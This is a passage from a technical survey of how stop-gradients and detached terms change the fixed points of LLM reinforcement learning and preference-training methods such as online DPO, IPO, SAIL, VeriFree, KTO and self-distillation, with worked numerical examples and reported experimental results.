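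- It can accept or reject a whole response according to its total weight. A rejected response contributes nothing to the reward gradient but still counts when the program averages the loss, so rejections also make the step smaller.

A fixed cap on the weight doesn't suit every token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the mismatch behaves like a shift in a token's log-odds, and that the size of this shift depends much less on the token's probability than the size of the weight does. The paper therefore caps the shift instead. If the cap lets a token's odds at most double, the largest possible weight is 1.82 for a token with a sampling probability of 0.1, but only 1.05 for one at 0.9. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average over five benchmarks. It is still biased, and the size of the bias depends on how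 much of the weight the cap removes. Accuracy on held-out problems fell when the method also limited downward shifts.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that capping or masking the importance weights sometimes only delayed collapse, and proposes changing the learning rate during the run instead. Lowering the learning rate can't move a fixed point of the expected update, so if that remedy works, those runs probably collapsed because of instability or noise rather than a shifted fixed point.

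## Preference losses trained on the model's own responses

Policy gradient methods train on the policy's own responses and need corrections when the samples are old. The original form of DPO instead trains on a fixed set of response pairs and never samples from the policy. Many projects now run preference losses online, meaning that the current policy generates both responses and a person or another model labels the better one. The parameters then affect which pairs the loss covers, but the usual code leaves this effect out of the gradient.

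### DPO and IPO on a fixed dataset

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a judge prefers y to y′, and let

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)]

In this notation, the DPO loss given earlier is −log σ(βh(y_w, y_l)). Its derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a score r(y) and

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

After averaging over the judge's random label, the gradient of the loss on a pair is

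−β [P(y ≻ y′) − σ(βh(y, y′))] ∇h(y, y′)

This is zero when βh(y, y′) equals r(y) − r(y′). The KL-regularised optimum π* satisfies that condition for every pair, so the solution doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every response appears in the data. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that DPO has infinitely many solutions if the data omit some responses. Some of these solutions give almost no probability to any response in the data.

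Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't assume that responses have scores. Its loss is

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the strength of the pull towards π_ref, as β does in DPO. If the judge always prefers the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, while the IPO loss reaches its minimum at h = 1/(2τ).

Averaging the IPO loss over the label gives, apart from a constant,

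(h(y, y′) − [P(y ≻ y′) − ½]/τ)²

IPO therefore fits differences in log-ratios to preferences by least squares. If both responses come from a distribution μ, the best fit sets each response's log-ratio to the average of its targets, plus a shared constant. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ)

where P(y ≻ μ) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from μ. Unlike DPO's solution under the Bradley–Terry model, this one can change with the source of the pairs.

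DPO and IPO also scale preferences differently. Suppose there are two responses, the judge prefers the better one with probability 0.8, the reference policy gives both equal probability, and β = τ = 0.5. DPO converts the preference into a score difference of log 4, or 1.39, and the trained policy gives the better response probability 0.941. IPO uses the amount by which the preference probability exceeds ½, which is 0.3, and the trained policy gives the better response probability 0.646. When the preference probability is near ½, DPO's score difference is about four times this excess, so DPO with β = 4τ behaves much like IPO.

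### The fixed point of online IPO

Online IPO draws both responses from sg(π). At each step, the program treats the current policy as a fixed source of pairs and moves towards the IPO solution for that source. Training stops when the policy already is that solution, so μ = π and

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

The policy appears on both sides of the equation because it is fitted to comparisons of responses it generates. In performative prediction, such a policy is called a stable point, meaning that it is the best fit to the comparisons its own responses produce.

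Calandriello and colleagues show that this policy is also the equilibrium of a game. Two players each choose a policy, and the first player's payoff is

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ KL(π₂‖π_ref)

The second player's payoff is the same with the roles reversed. If π₂ is fixed, the last term is a constant, and the first player faces the ordinary KL-regularised problem with P(y ≻ π₂) as the reward. The best reply is therefore π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π₂)/τ), rescaled to sum to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The online IPO fixed point is its own best reply, so two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

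The match extends to the updates. Write g(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The gradient of the detached loss is

2E[ (g(y) − g(y′) − [P(y ≻ y′) − ½]/τ) (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)) ]

Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both factors, so the ∇log π(y) part and the ∇log π(y′) part contribute equally. Averaging over y′ then leaves some terms that don't depend on y, and the zero-mean identity removes them. The descent direction is

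(4/τ) E[ (P(y ≻ π) − τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]) ∇log π(y) ]

Apart from the factor 4/τ, this is the policy gradient for a player facing a frozen copy of itself, which is the usual meaning of self-play. Online IPO changes the probabilities of both responses in a pair, whereas the plain policy gradient changes only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both responses reduces the variance of the gradient estimate.

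Self-play needs a stop-gradient on the opponent. A policy beats itself exactly half the time whatever it does, so if gradients flowed through both copies, the preference part of the payoff would have zero gradient. Only the KL penalty would remain, and training would return the policy to π_ref. As with GRPO's advantages, there is a learning signal only because part of the comparison is detached.

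### What the sampling term would reward

For a loss ℓ(y, y′), differentiating through the sampling adds

E[ ℓ(y, y′) (∇log π(y) + ∇log π(y′)) ]

to the gradient. Descending along this term makes both responses in a pair more likely if the pair's loss is below average, and less likely if it is above average. The rejected response gets as much credit as the preferred one.

The IPO loss is low when the judge's preference is predictable. For a perfectly fitted pair, it equals 1/(4τ²) − (P − ½)²/τ². With τ = 0.5, the loss is 1 for an evenly matched pair (P = 0.5) and 0.64 for a pair with P = 0.8. A pair of identical responses also has a loss of 1, because its h is always zero.

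In the two-response example, let p be the probability of the better response and θ its log-odds. The policy draws two different responses with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average loss is

1 − 2p(1 − p) θ(1.2 − θ)

With the sampling detached, the factor 2p(1 − p), which is the probability of drawing two different responses, only scales the update, and training stops at θ = 0.6, or p = 0.646. The full gradient also raises this probability by moving p towards ½, so training stops at θ = 0.552, or p = 0.635. The loss is 0.8341 there instead of 0.8353 because the policy produces fewer identical pairs, although the judge's preferences are the same in both cases.

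| Stated objective | Detached update | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| IPO loss on the policy's own pairs | 0.646 | 0.635 |
| Payoff against the policy itself | 0.646 | 0.500 |

Both rows have the same detached update, apart from scale, but their dropped terms are different. Identifying what a stop-gradient has removed therefore requires knowing both the update and the objective it was meant to optimize.

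If the program discards identical pairs and averages over the rest, the IPO loss gives 0.646 either way, because only one kind of pair remains. With three or more responses, the policy can still influence which pairs of different responses it produces, so discarding identical pairs doesn't generally remove the incentive.

### Online DPO has a different target

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, π* minimizes the DPO loss for any source of response pairs. Calandriello and colleagues prove that π* therefore remains a stationary point when the policy generates its own pairs, as long as no gradient passes through the sampling.

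DPO's fixed point is generally not the equilibrium of the preference game. With two responses and the same regularisation strength, they coincide only if the judge is indifferent between the responses. In the example, the fixed point is 0.941 and the equilibrium is 0.646. Setting DPO's β to 2.31 would make them match here, but with more responses a single β usually can't correct every pair.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online methods by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarise articles, using labels from a separate preference model. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, a larger language model, online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 60.8% of the time. The best regularisation strengths were 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, a ratio close to the fourfold difference in scale, though the search covered only five values.

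Online IPO also won 79.1% of comparisons with reinforcement learning on a reward model. That figure probably overstates its advantage, because the researchers used the reinforcement learning checkpoint from step 10,000 and chose the other methods' checkpoints, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well they did against it.

The same experiment included two methods that draw some or all of their samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies. IPO-MD draws both responses from

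π_m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) π_ref(y)^m

Changing the source of the response pairs changes the policy that training converges to. At IPO-MD's fixed point, π is the best reply to π_m, and π_m is the equilibrium of the game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − m). Nash-MD-PG, which draws one response from π and the opponent's from π_m, has the same fixed points for the same τ but a different update. IPO-MD beat Nash-MD-PG 60.8% of the time, but their tuned values of τ were 1 and 0.008, so they had different target policies. We therefore can't tell from this result which update is better at reaching a shared target. IPO-MD and online IPO were statistically indistinguishable.

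### Cyclic preferences and extragradient steps

An equilibrium can exist even when no set of scores fits the preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. Bradley–Terry scores would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Cycles like this can arise when a group votes, even if each person's ranking is consistent. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third, so every response wins half its comparisons. Online DPO has the same stationary point here because of the symmetry.

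Plain self-play may not settle at the equilibrium. If the policy produces slightly too much A, C becomes the best reply and its probability rises. B then becomes the best reply, and then A again. Without a KL penalty, training circles the equilibrium and drifts slowly outwards, as in the earlier two-parameter example. The penalty pulls the policy inwards, but may be too weak to stop the drift.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, address this with a method that looks one step ahead. With a separate logit for each response, one update works as follows:

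1. Take a trial step using preferences against the current policy.
2. Return to the starting parameters.
3. Take the real step using preferences against the trial policy.

The opponent in step 3 has already begun to adjust, which counters the rotation. The table shows the factor by which one update multiplies a small displacement from the equilibrium in the cycle above, using exact preferences and a step size of 1. The plain version stops after the trial step.

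| τ | Plain update | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 0.985 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.884 |

After 100 updates with τ = 0, the plain version multiplies the displacement by 4.4, while extragradient reduces it to 23% of its original size. At τ = 0.01, the plain version converges only if the step size is below about 0.66. All versions have the same fixed point for a given τ, so the choice of method affects only its stability.

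Zhou and colleagues implement both steps with an IPO loss. They draw y and y′ from a uniform distribution and compare each with a third response from the policy:

E[ (h(y, y′) − [P(y ≻ sg(π)) − P(y′ ≻ sg(π))]/τ)² ]

In step 3, the trial policy replaces sg(π). Uniform sampling keeps rare responses from getting smaller updates, and the gradient then matches the theoretical step exactly. The method therefore avoids the separate optimisation problem that many earlier methods solve approximately at every round.

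The final policy provably converges to the equilibrium. With exact preferences, each update multiplies the bound on KL(π*‖π) by 1 − ητ, where π* is now the equilibrium and η is the step size. Noisy preferences add an error that grows with the noise variance. The usual guarantee for the plain method, online mirror descent, covers only the average of all the policies from a run, and using that average would require storing and running every one of them.

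The theorem requires the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. This limit is about 1/7 for three responses, but practically zero for a language model because n is so large. The proof also assumes that every response has its own parameter.

In simulations, extragradient had its largest advantage at τ = 0.01 and performed about the same as the plain method at larger values, consistent with the table. Zhou and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. A fine-tuned preference model served as the judge during training and testing. Since a model can't sample uniformly from all sensible responses, they approximated uniform sampling by drawing from the ten most likely tokens at a high temperature.

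EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference policy 76.9% and 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.8% and 71.8% for the plain version. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat the plain version 56–58% of the time. It beat magnetic preference optimization, another method with a guarantee for the final policy, 51–53% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that cycles caused these gaps. Magnetic preference optimization did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly, which Zhou and colleagues cite as evidence of non-transitive preferences. But both methods beat the reference, so the three policies don't form a cycle.

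### The case for keeping the sampling term

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) treats the dependence of the data on the policy as part of the problem to solve. It splits learning from preferences into two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given reward model. The outer problem is to choose the reward model that best predicts preferences between responses from that policy. Changing the reward model changes the policy and therefore the comparisons, and *PARL* argues that ignoring this gives the wrong objective and leads to worse policies.

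The full gradient of the outer problem needs the derivative of the best policy's parameters θ* with respect to the reward parameters ν. If V is the inner objective, its gradient with respect to θ is zero at θ*. Differentiating that condition gives

∇_ν θ* = −(∇²_{νθ} V)(∇²_θ V)⁻¹

The matrix to be inverted has one row and one column for each policy parameter, so inverting it is infeasible for a large language model. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, takes a limited number of policy steps instead of solving the inner problem fully. They report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks.

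Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, remove the nested problem for language models. They write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, and the outer objective becomes

J(θ) = E[log σ(βh(y_w, y_l))], with both responses drawn from π

This is the online DPO loss with its sign reversed and no stop-gradient on the sampling. Its gradient is the usual online DPO update plus

E[ log σ(βh(y_w, y_l)) (∇log π(y_w) + ∇log π(y_l)) ]

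Ding and colleagues interpret the extra term as encouraging the policy to produce diverse pairs, which helps it explore.

Both approaches can train on fresh responses, but they differ in what counts as success. A policy can improve on the SAIL objective by making its own comparisons easier to predict. The detached methods use the loss only to fit preferences, and the resulting policy is judged by its reward or win rate. The sampling term becomes a problem when the outer objective is a prediction loss. PARL's general form also allows an outer objective that measures the quality of the behaviour directly. The sampling term is then an ordinary policy gradient, so there is no reason to drop it.

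The difference can be large. Take Bradley–Terry preferences with scores of 1 and 0, an even reference policy and β = 0.5, and multiply the extra term by a coefficient λ:

| λ | Final probability of the better response |
|---|---|
| 0 (online DPO) | 0.881 |
| 0.3 | 0.830 |
| 1 (full SAIL gradient) | 0.756 |

Online DPO converges to π*. Because the judge's choices are partly random, the loss at π* isn't zero, and the policy can still lower it by changing which pairs it produces. At λ = 1, the share of pairs with two different responses rises from 21% to 37%. This is the diversity Ding and colleagues describe, but the policy achieves it by producing the worse response more often. J improves from −0.670 to −0.660, while the expected reward minus the KL penalty falls from 0.717 to 0.687. If the aim is exploration, reducing λ to zero during training would keep the early benefit without changing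 what training converges to.

Recent theory shows that the full objective is also harder to optimise. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study models whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters before normalisation. They prove that J curves downwards in every direction only within about 0.174/β of the starting parameters. Adding a sufficiently strong forward-KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), which they call reverse, extends this guarantee to a larger bounded region. The penalised objective then has a single maximum there for gradient ascent to find, but the penalty changes where that maximum is.

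In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) consider a judge whose preference probabilities may be wrong by up to ρ. Protecting against the worst case adds a penalty of ρβ E[|h(y, y′)|] to the loss. This penalty is convex for a fixed set of pairs and a log-linear policy, but sampling the pairs from the policy makes it non-convex. They therefore guarantee only reaching an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best one. The full gradient can also reduce the penalty by changing which pairs are sampled. A policy that always gives the same response has h = 0 on every pair, so its penalty is zero however far it is from π_ref.

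### Experiments with the extra gradient

Ding and colleagues tested three versions of SAIL on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, mixing new pairs or labels into an existing dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses. The table gives the best improvement in win rate over DPO and the extra training time. DDP has a different extra term, which comes from the policy labelling the pairs, and DPP has both.

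| Version | New responses from | New labels from | Win-rate improvement | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | – | The policy | 3.9% | 12% |
| DPP | The policy | The policy | 11.6% | 86% |
| DPR | The policy | A reward model | 11.4% | 189% |

DPR is the most relevant version because its only extra term is the sampling term. With larger models, it raised the win rate from 34.2% to 42.3% for Phi-3 and from 39.1% to 47.2% for Llama 3 8B. DPP reached 46.7% and 50.4%, but in the smaller model it became unstable when the coefficient exceeded 0.4 or new pairs made up more than 30% of the mixture.

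These gains don't show the effect of the sampling term alone, because the DPO baseline trained only on the fixed dataset, while DPR also had new responses and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label them. Online DPO with the same responses and labels would have been the right comparison.

The sample code in the *SAIL* appendix also differs from the derivation. It divides the extra term by the response's log-probability, which is negative, so the term changes sign as well as size. For a pair with log σ(βh) = −0.7 and a response with a log-probability of −200, the derived term pushes the response's log-probability down with a strength of 0.7, while the code pushes it up with a strength of 0.0035. If the experiments used this code, they tested a weak push towards pairs with a high loss, the opposite of what J rewards.

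Wu and colleagues compared DPO, SAIL and SAIL with their forward-KL penalty. GPT-4 again compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones, and the table gives the percentage of wins:

| Model and dataset | DPO | SAIL | SAIL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26 | 29 | 43 |
| Qwen 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, UltraFeedback | 11 | 15 | 30 |
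| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22 | 23 | 34 |

SAIL beats DPO by 1 to 4 points, much less than the gain from the penalty. Win rates also leave out ties. With the penalty, Phi-3 won twice as often as with plain SAIL, but it also lost more often, and its average score was slightly lower.

It is unclear whether these runs included the sampling term. The convergence proof assumes unbiased estimates of the full gradient, but the algorithm as written samples pairs, computes the loss and differentiates it. A program that followed these steps would therefore leave out the sampling term and run online DPO with an optional penalty.

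A master's paper by Agrawal, also titled *SAIL*, comes closest to testing the sampling term in isolation. Agrawal trained GPT-2 in rounds, with each round's pairs coming from the previous round's model, and compared DPO with DPO plus λ times the sampling term. Agrawal reports higher scores with the extra term on generating positive film reviews (λ of about 0.3) and answering questions (λ of about 0.1). The results cover one small model and appear only in graphs. Such low values of λ are easier to justify if the term is treated as an exploration bonus than as part of the true gradient, since maximising J would require λ = 1.

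## Rewards and targets computed by the model being trained

In online preference training, the policy generates the responses and a separate judge labels them. In other methods, the policy also scores its own responses or supplies the target it learns from. The reward r then depends on the policy's parameters θ, and detaching it drops the direct term of the full gradient, E[∇r]. For the log-ratio in a KL-penalised reward, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the direct term averages to zero. For most other rewards, dropping the term changes where training converges, sometimes for the better.

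### A reward for calibrated confidence

Suppose a model assigns a probability to each option of a question and then samples its answer. On a set of questions that it can't tell apart, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. Let p be the probability it assigns to A and θ the log-odds.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). Training raises p to 1, so the model becomes certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

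Now let the reward be correctness minus the stated probability of the chosen answer. Choosing A earns 0.7 − p on average, and choosing B earns 0.3 − (1 − p) = p − 0.7. The expected reward is

p(0.7 − p) + (1 − p)(p − 0.7) = 2.4p − 2p² − 0.7

| Reward | Expected update to θ | Final p |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.4 p(1 − p) | 1 |
| Correctness minus stated probability, detached | (1.4 − 2p) p(1 − p) | 0.7 |
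| Correctness minus stated probability, full gradient | (2.4 − 4p) p(1 − p) | 0.6 |

The detached update stops at the calibrated value, p = 0.7, where both options have the same expected reward. The model's expected reward is 0 there but 0.02 at p = 0.6, because less is subtracted from its rewards when it states lower probabilities. The full gradient therefore trains the model to understate its confidence.

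With more than two options, let p_k be the stated probability of option k and d_k how often it is right. The detached update is

Σ_k (d_k − p_k) ∇p_k = −∇ ½ Σ_k (p_k − d_k)²

The sum on the right is the Brier score, apart from a constant from the randomness of the outcomes. The true frequencies minimise it, so the detached update converges to p_k = d_k if the model can represent them. The full gradient has 2p_k in place of p_k, and with K options, training on it converges to ½(d_k + 1/K), halfway between the true frequencies and a uniform guess. For example, a model that always knows which of two answers is right would end up giving that answer a probability of 75%.

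In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a language model with the detached version of this reward. The model returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. After 200 steps of supervised training, they sampled 32 answers per question from the model's probabilities and subtracted the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.

The advantages were not divided by the standard deviation because that would remove the size of the difference in reward. In the two-option case, the right option always has the higher reward, so the advantages after division would be the same as for plain correctness, and training would again drive p to 1.

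Accuracy on 10,027 test questions was 71.7%, compared with 72.0% for supervised training throughout. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.076 instead of 0.093, and was lower in all three pairs of runs. But the model gave a confident answer to 21.6% of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence, compared with 17.5% under supervised training.

The supervised loss was the sum of cross-entropy and the Brier score. With cross-entropy alone, the calibration error was 0.104, so across the three results, calibration error falls as the Brier score's share of the training signal grows. Gan and colleagues compared the detached reward only with supervised losses, so the experiment supports the link to the Brier score but doesn't test the predicted shift to 0.6.

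### Scoring reasoning by the likelihood of a known answer

Many questions have a reference answer but no program that can check a freely worded response against it. The model can still score its own reasoning. It writes the reasoning z, the training code appends the reference answer a\*, and the model computes π(a\*|z), the probability of generating that answer after z.

VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, uses this probability as the reward. Its full gradient is

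E[ π(a\*|z) (∇log π(z) + ∇log π(a\*|z)) ]

The first part of the gradient trains the reasoning, the second trains the answer, and VeriFree keeps both. If only one wording of the answer is correct, their sum has the same expected value as the gradient of an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and it has lower variance because VeriFree doesn't sample the answer.

JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses the log-probability instead:

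E[ log π(a\*|z) ∇log π(z) + ∇log π(a\*|z) ]

The direct term is now ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, with the model's own reasoning as context. JEPO keeps this term and gives it an adjustable weight. Its main version averages π(a\*|z) over several samples of reasoning before taking the logarithm.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes a score by averaging the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, subtracting the same average computed without any reasoning, and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. It treats this score as a constant, so its update has no direct term.

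Without that term, RLPR barely trains the answer. Its update also multiplies the log-probability of the model's own answer by the score, but the score depends only on the reasoning before that answer. The answer's part of the update therefore averages zero on fresh samples, by the zero-mean identity.

Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time after method A and 30% of the time after method B, and that reasoning and answers have separate parameters. With both terms, training converges to a 100% success rate. Without the direct term, the model learns to always choose method A but still answers correctly 60% of the time. In a real network, reasoning and answers share parameters, so training one also changes the other.

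### Ablations of the direct term

Tang and colleagues varied the weight of the direct term. On MATH, where answers are short, weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best. They suggest that a larger weight makes the model memorise the answer whatever reasoning comes before it. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar concern about JEPO. If the reasoning leads to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the direct term still trains the model to write 6. VeriFree gives such cases little weight because π(a\*|z) is small.

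On mathematical proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best. When Tang and colleagues removed the direct term from a 70-billion-parameter model's training, the likelihood of the reference proofs in the test set levelled off at a lower value. They suggest that the reasoning here is only an outline, and that the model still has to learn to write the proof. The result is also partly due to the choice of measure, since the direct term trains the same likelihood that is measured on the test set.

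The comparison between RLPR and VeriFree is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both, and RLPR averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks against 49.4 for VeriFree. But RLPR also uses a different score, a correction for easy answers and a filter for uninformative questions. When they replaced RLPR's average token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer, its result on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, fell from 55.4 to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. VeriFree, which uses the whole-answer likelihood with the direct term, reached 47.6. The direct term may explain part of VeriFree's lead over this version of RLPR, but VeriFree also trains only on answers shorter than seven tokens, for which the likelihood is less erratic.

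*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores using a loss that includes both terms. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. "Most likely" is accuracy when the model always picks its most likely token, and "sampled" is accuracy when it samples. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers, so lower is better.

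| Reward | Most likely | Sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability of the answer (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |

The 70% example explains the pattern. Suppose the same reasoning leads to answer A in 70% of cases and B in the rest. The probability reward is highest when the model gives A a probability of 1, while the log-probability reward is highest when it gives A a probability of 0.7. If each model gives its most likely answer, both answer A and are right 70% of the time. If their answers are sampled, the first model is still right 70% of the time and the second only 58%, but the second gives B its correct probability of 0.3. As with the stated-probability reward, the choice is between a model that always gives the best single answer and one that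 gives accurate probabilities.

The two rewards differ more on long answers. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. VeriFree multiplies both of its terms by this probability, so the model barely changes. On proofs, the Llama model's perplexity stayed at 3.62 with the probability reward, while the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04.

Supervised training without any reasoning also reached 3.04, and the log-probability reward shortened the reasoning from 474 tokens to 9. The direct term therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that answers were initially less likely after longer reasoning, so the sampling term favored shorter reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Tang and colleagues beat supervised training on proofs, but with about ten times as much training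 and larger batches.

### Scores that reinforce themselves

When there is no reference answer, a program can reward each response that agrees with the majority of its group. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer nearly always wins the majority in a large group, so training raises its probability to 1. Two equally likely answers are an unstable fixed point, because any small imbalance between them grows. Restoring the gradient term that the stop-gradient drops wouldn't help, because expected agreement is also highest when the model always gives the same answer.

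*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) removes the answer's tokens from the loss, so the majority reward can change only the reasoning. This blocks the easiest way to raise agreement, which is to repeat one answer regardless of the reasoning. But if most lines of reasoning lead to the same wrong answer, the update still reinforces them.

Weights computed from a model's own predictions can reinforce themselves too, and there a stop-gradient does help. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model to locate errors in solutions when the labels only show whether the whole solution failed. The model predicts an error probability p_i for each stage of the solution, and the program averages them with weights w_i that are larger for higher predictions. The derivative of the average p̂ with respect to p_i is

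w_i, if the weights are detached

w_i (1 + (p_i − p̂)/α), if they are not

where a small α concentrates the weight on the highest prediction. Take two stages with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, and α = 0.2. The weights are 0.982 and 0.018. Learning that the solution failed raises both predictions if the weights are detached. With the full gradient, the second derivative is −0.053, so the same label lowers the prediction for the second stage. The model becomes surer of its first guess about where the error is, although the label contains no information about that.

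### KTO's reference point

KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on single responses that people have marked as good or bad. It compares each response's log-ratio with a reference point z₀, an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref). Apart from weights and constants, the loss for a response is

good: −σ( β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − z₀) )

bad: −σ( β(z₀ − log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]) )

The reference point z₀ depends on the policy, but KTO detaches it, which Ethayarajh and colleagues say is for stability. With the stop-gradient, z₀ only determines where the logistic function flattens out, and therefore how much each example still contributes.

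The two-response problem shows what the full gradient would do. Suppose the reference policy is even, z₀ is the exact divergence, and every example is a good one containing the first response. The log-ratio minus z₀ then simplifies to

(1 − p)θ

which is highest at p = 0.782. Beyond that point, making the response more likely raises the divergence faster than the log-ratio, so the full gradient stops there. The detached update continues towards p = 1.

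For a bad response, KTO's loss falls when z₀ rises, so the full gradient would also push the policy away from π_ref on other responses. In practice, KTO estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt with a response to another prompt. These responses aren't samples from the policy, so differentiating the estimate wouldn't give the gradient of the divergence. Training on the result would mainly change the probabilities of responses unrelated to their prompts.

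### Distillation on the student's own samples

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model gives a next-token distribution after every prefix. The usual loss adds up KL(p‖q) over the prefixes, where p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. The program can compute each divergence exactly by summing over the vocabulary. However, the update ignores each token's effect on later divergences, as it does with a token-level KL penalty in the loss.

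If the student can match the teacher everywhere, every divergence is zero at the solution, so the dropped term is also zero and the fixed point doesn't change. A smaller student usually can't match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the teacher starts with A or B equally often, and the student can match it perfectly after A but has a fixed divergence of 0.5 after B. The detached update still matches the teacher's first choice, giving B a probability of 0.5. The full gradient lowers that probability to 0.378, which reduces the total divergence from 0.25 to 0.219.

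With the full gradient, the student thus minimises the stated divergence by avoiding text where it imitates the teacher badly. This helps if the student would produce nonsense after B, but not if B leads to problems the student needs to practise.

### A teacher that is a copy of the student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, detach the teacher's distribution and minimise KL(p‖sg(q)) on the student's own prefixes. They prove that the gradient for each prefix is a policy gradient in which token a has the advantage

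log[q(a)/p(a)] + KL(p‖q)

The second part is a baseline, which makes the average advantage zero. The method therefore rewards tokens that would be more likely under the model if it were given the answer, just as putting k1 in the reward does when q is the reference policy.

Without the stop-gradient, the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the extra information, which would make the teacher more like the student. Suppose the student gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9. With separate parameters for the two and small equal steps, the full gradient makes them meet at 0.77, whereas the student reaches 0.9 if the teacher is detached.

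SimSiam, an image recognition method that Chen and He published in 2021, is a well-known example of this problem. It trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. A small extra network, the predictor, takes one output and has to match the other, which is detached. In their main test, a simple classifier trained on the network's outputs identified 67.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, because the network had collapsed to giving every picture the same output.

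Without the predictor, SimSiam collapsed even with the stop-gradient on one side. Its loss uses each version as the target once, so if the two sides are otherwise identical, the two detached gradients add up to exactly half the full gradient. Detaching then only halves the step size.

A self-distillation teacher can also change as the student learns, because they share parameters. If the program keeps the original teacher, the student in the example stops at 0.9. If it refreshes the teacher once the student has caught up, and the extra information still adds the same amount to the log-odds, the next stage ends at 0.988. If it recomputes the teacher at every step, the target stays above the student's probability, and training has no fixed point below 1. In practice, the extra information should matter less once the student gives the answer a high probability, which would slow the rise toward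 1.

A teacher that changes with the model can amplify mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that an imperfect teacher can reinforce tokens that look plausible in a response that is wrong overall. Their method recomputes the teacher at every step but limits its influence. It combines distillation with a right-or-wrong reward, applies the distillation loss only to responses with a positive advantage, and reduces that loss's weight towards the end of training. It also includes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. They report better stability and performance than GRPO and earlier self-distillation methods, which is evidence for the combination rather than for any one choice about the teacher.

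### Refreshed reference policies

Some training runs periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, so that the KL penalty no longer holds back further progress. Each stage that runs to convergence then multiplies the previous result by exp(r/β) again. After n stages, the policy is

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference policy. This is the same policy that a single stage would reach with a penalty of β/n.

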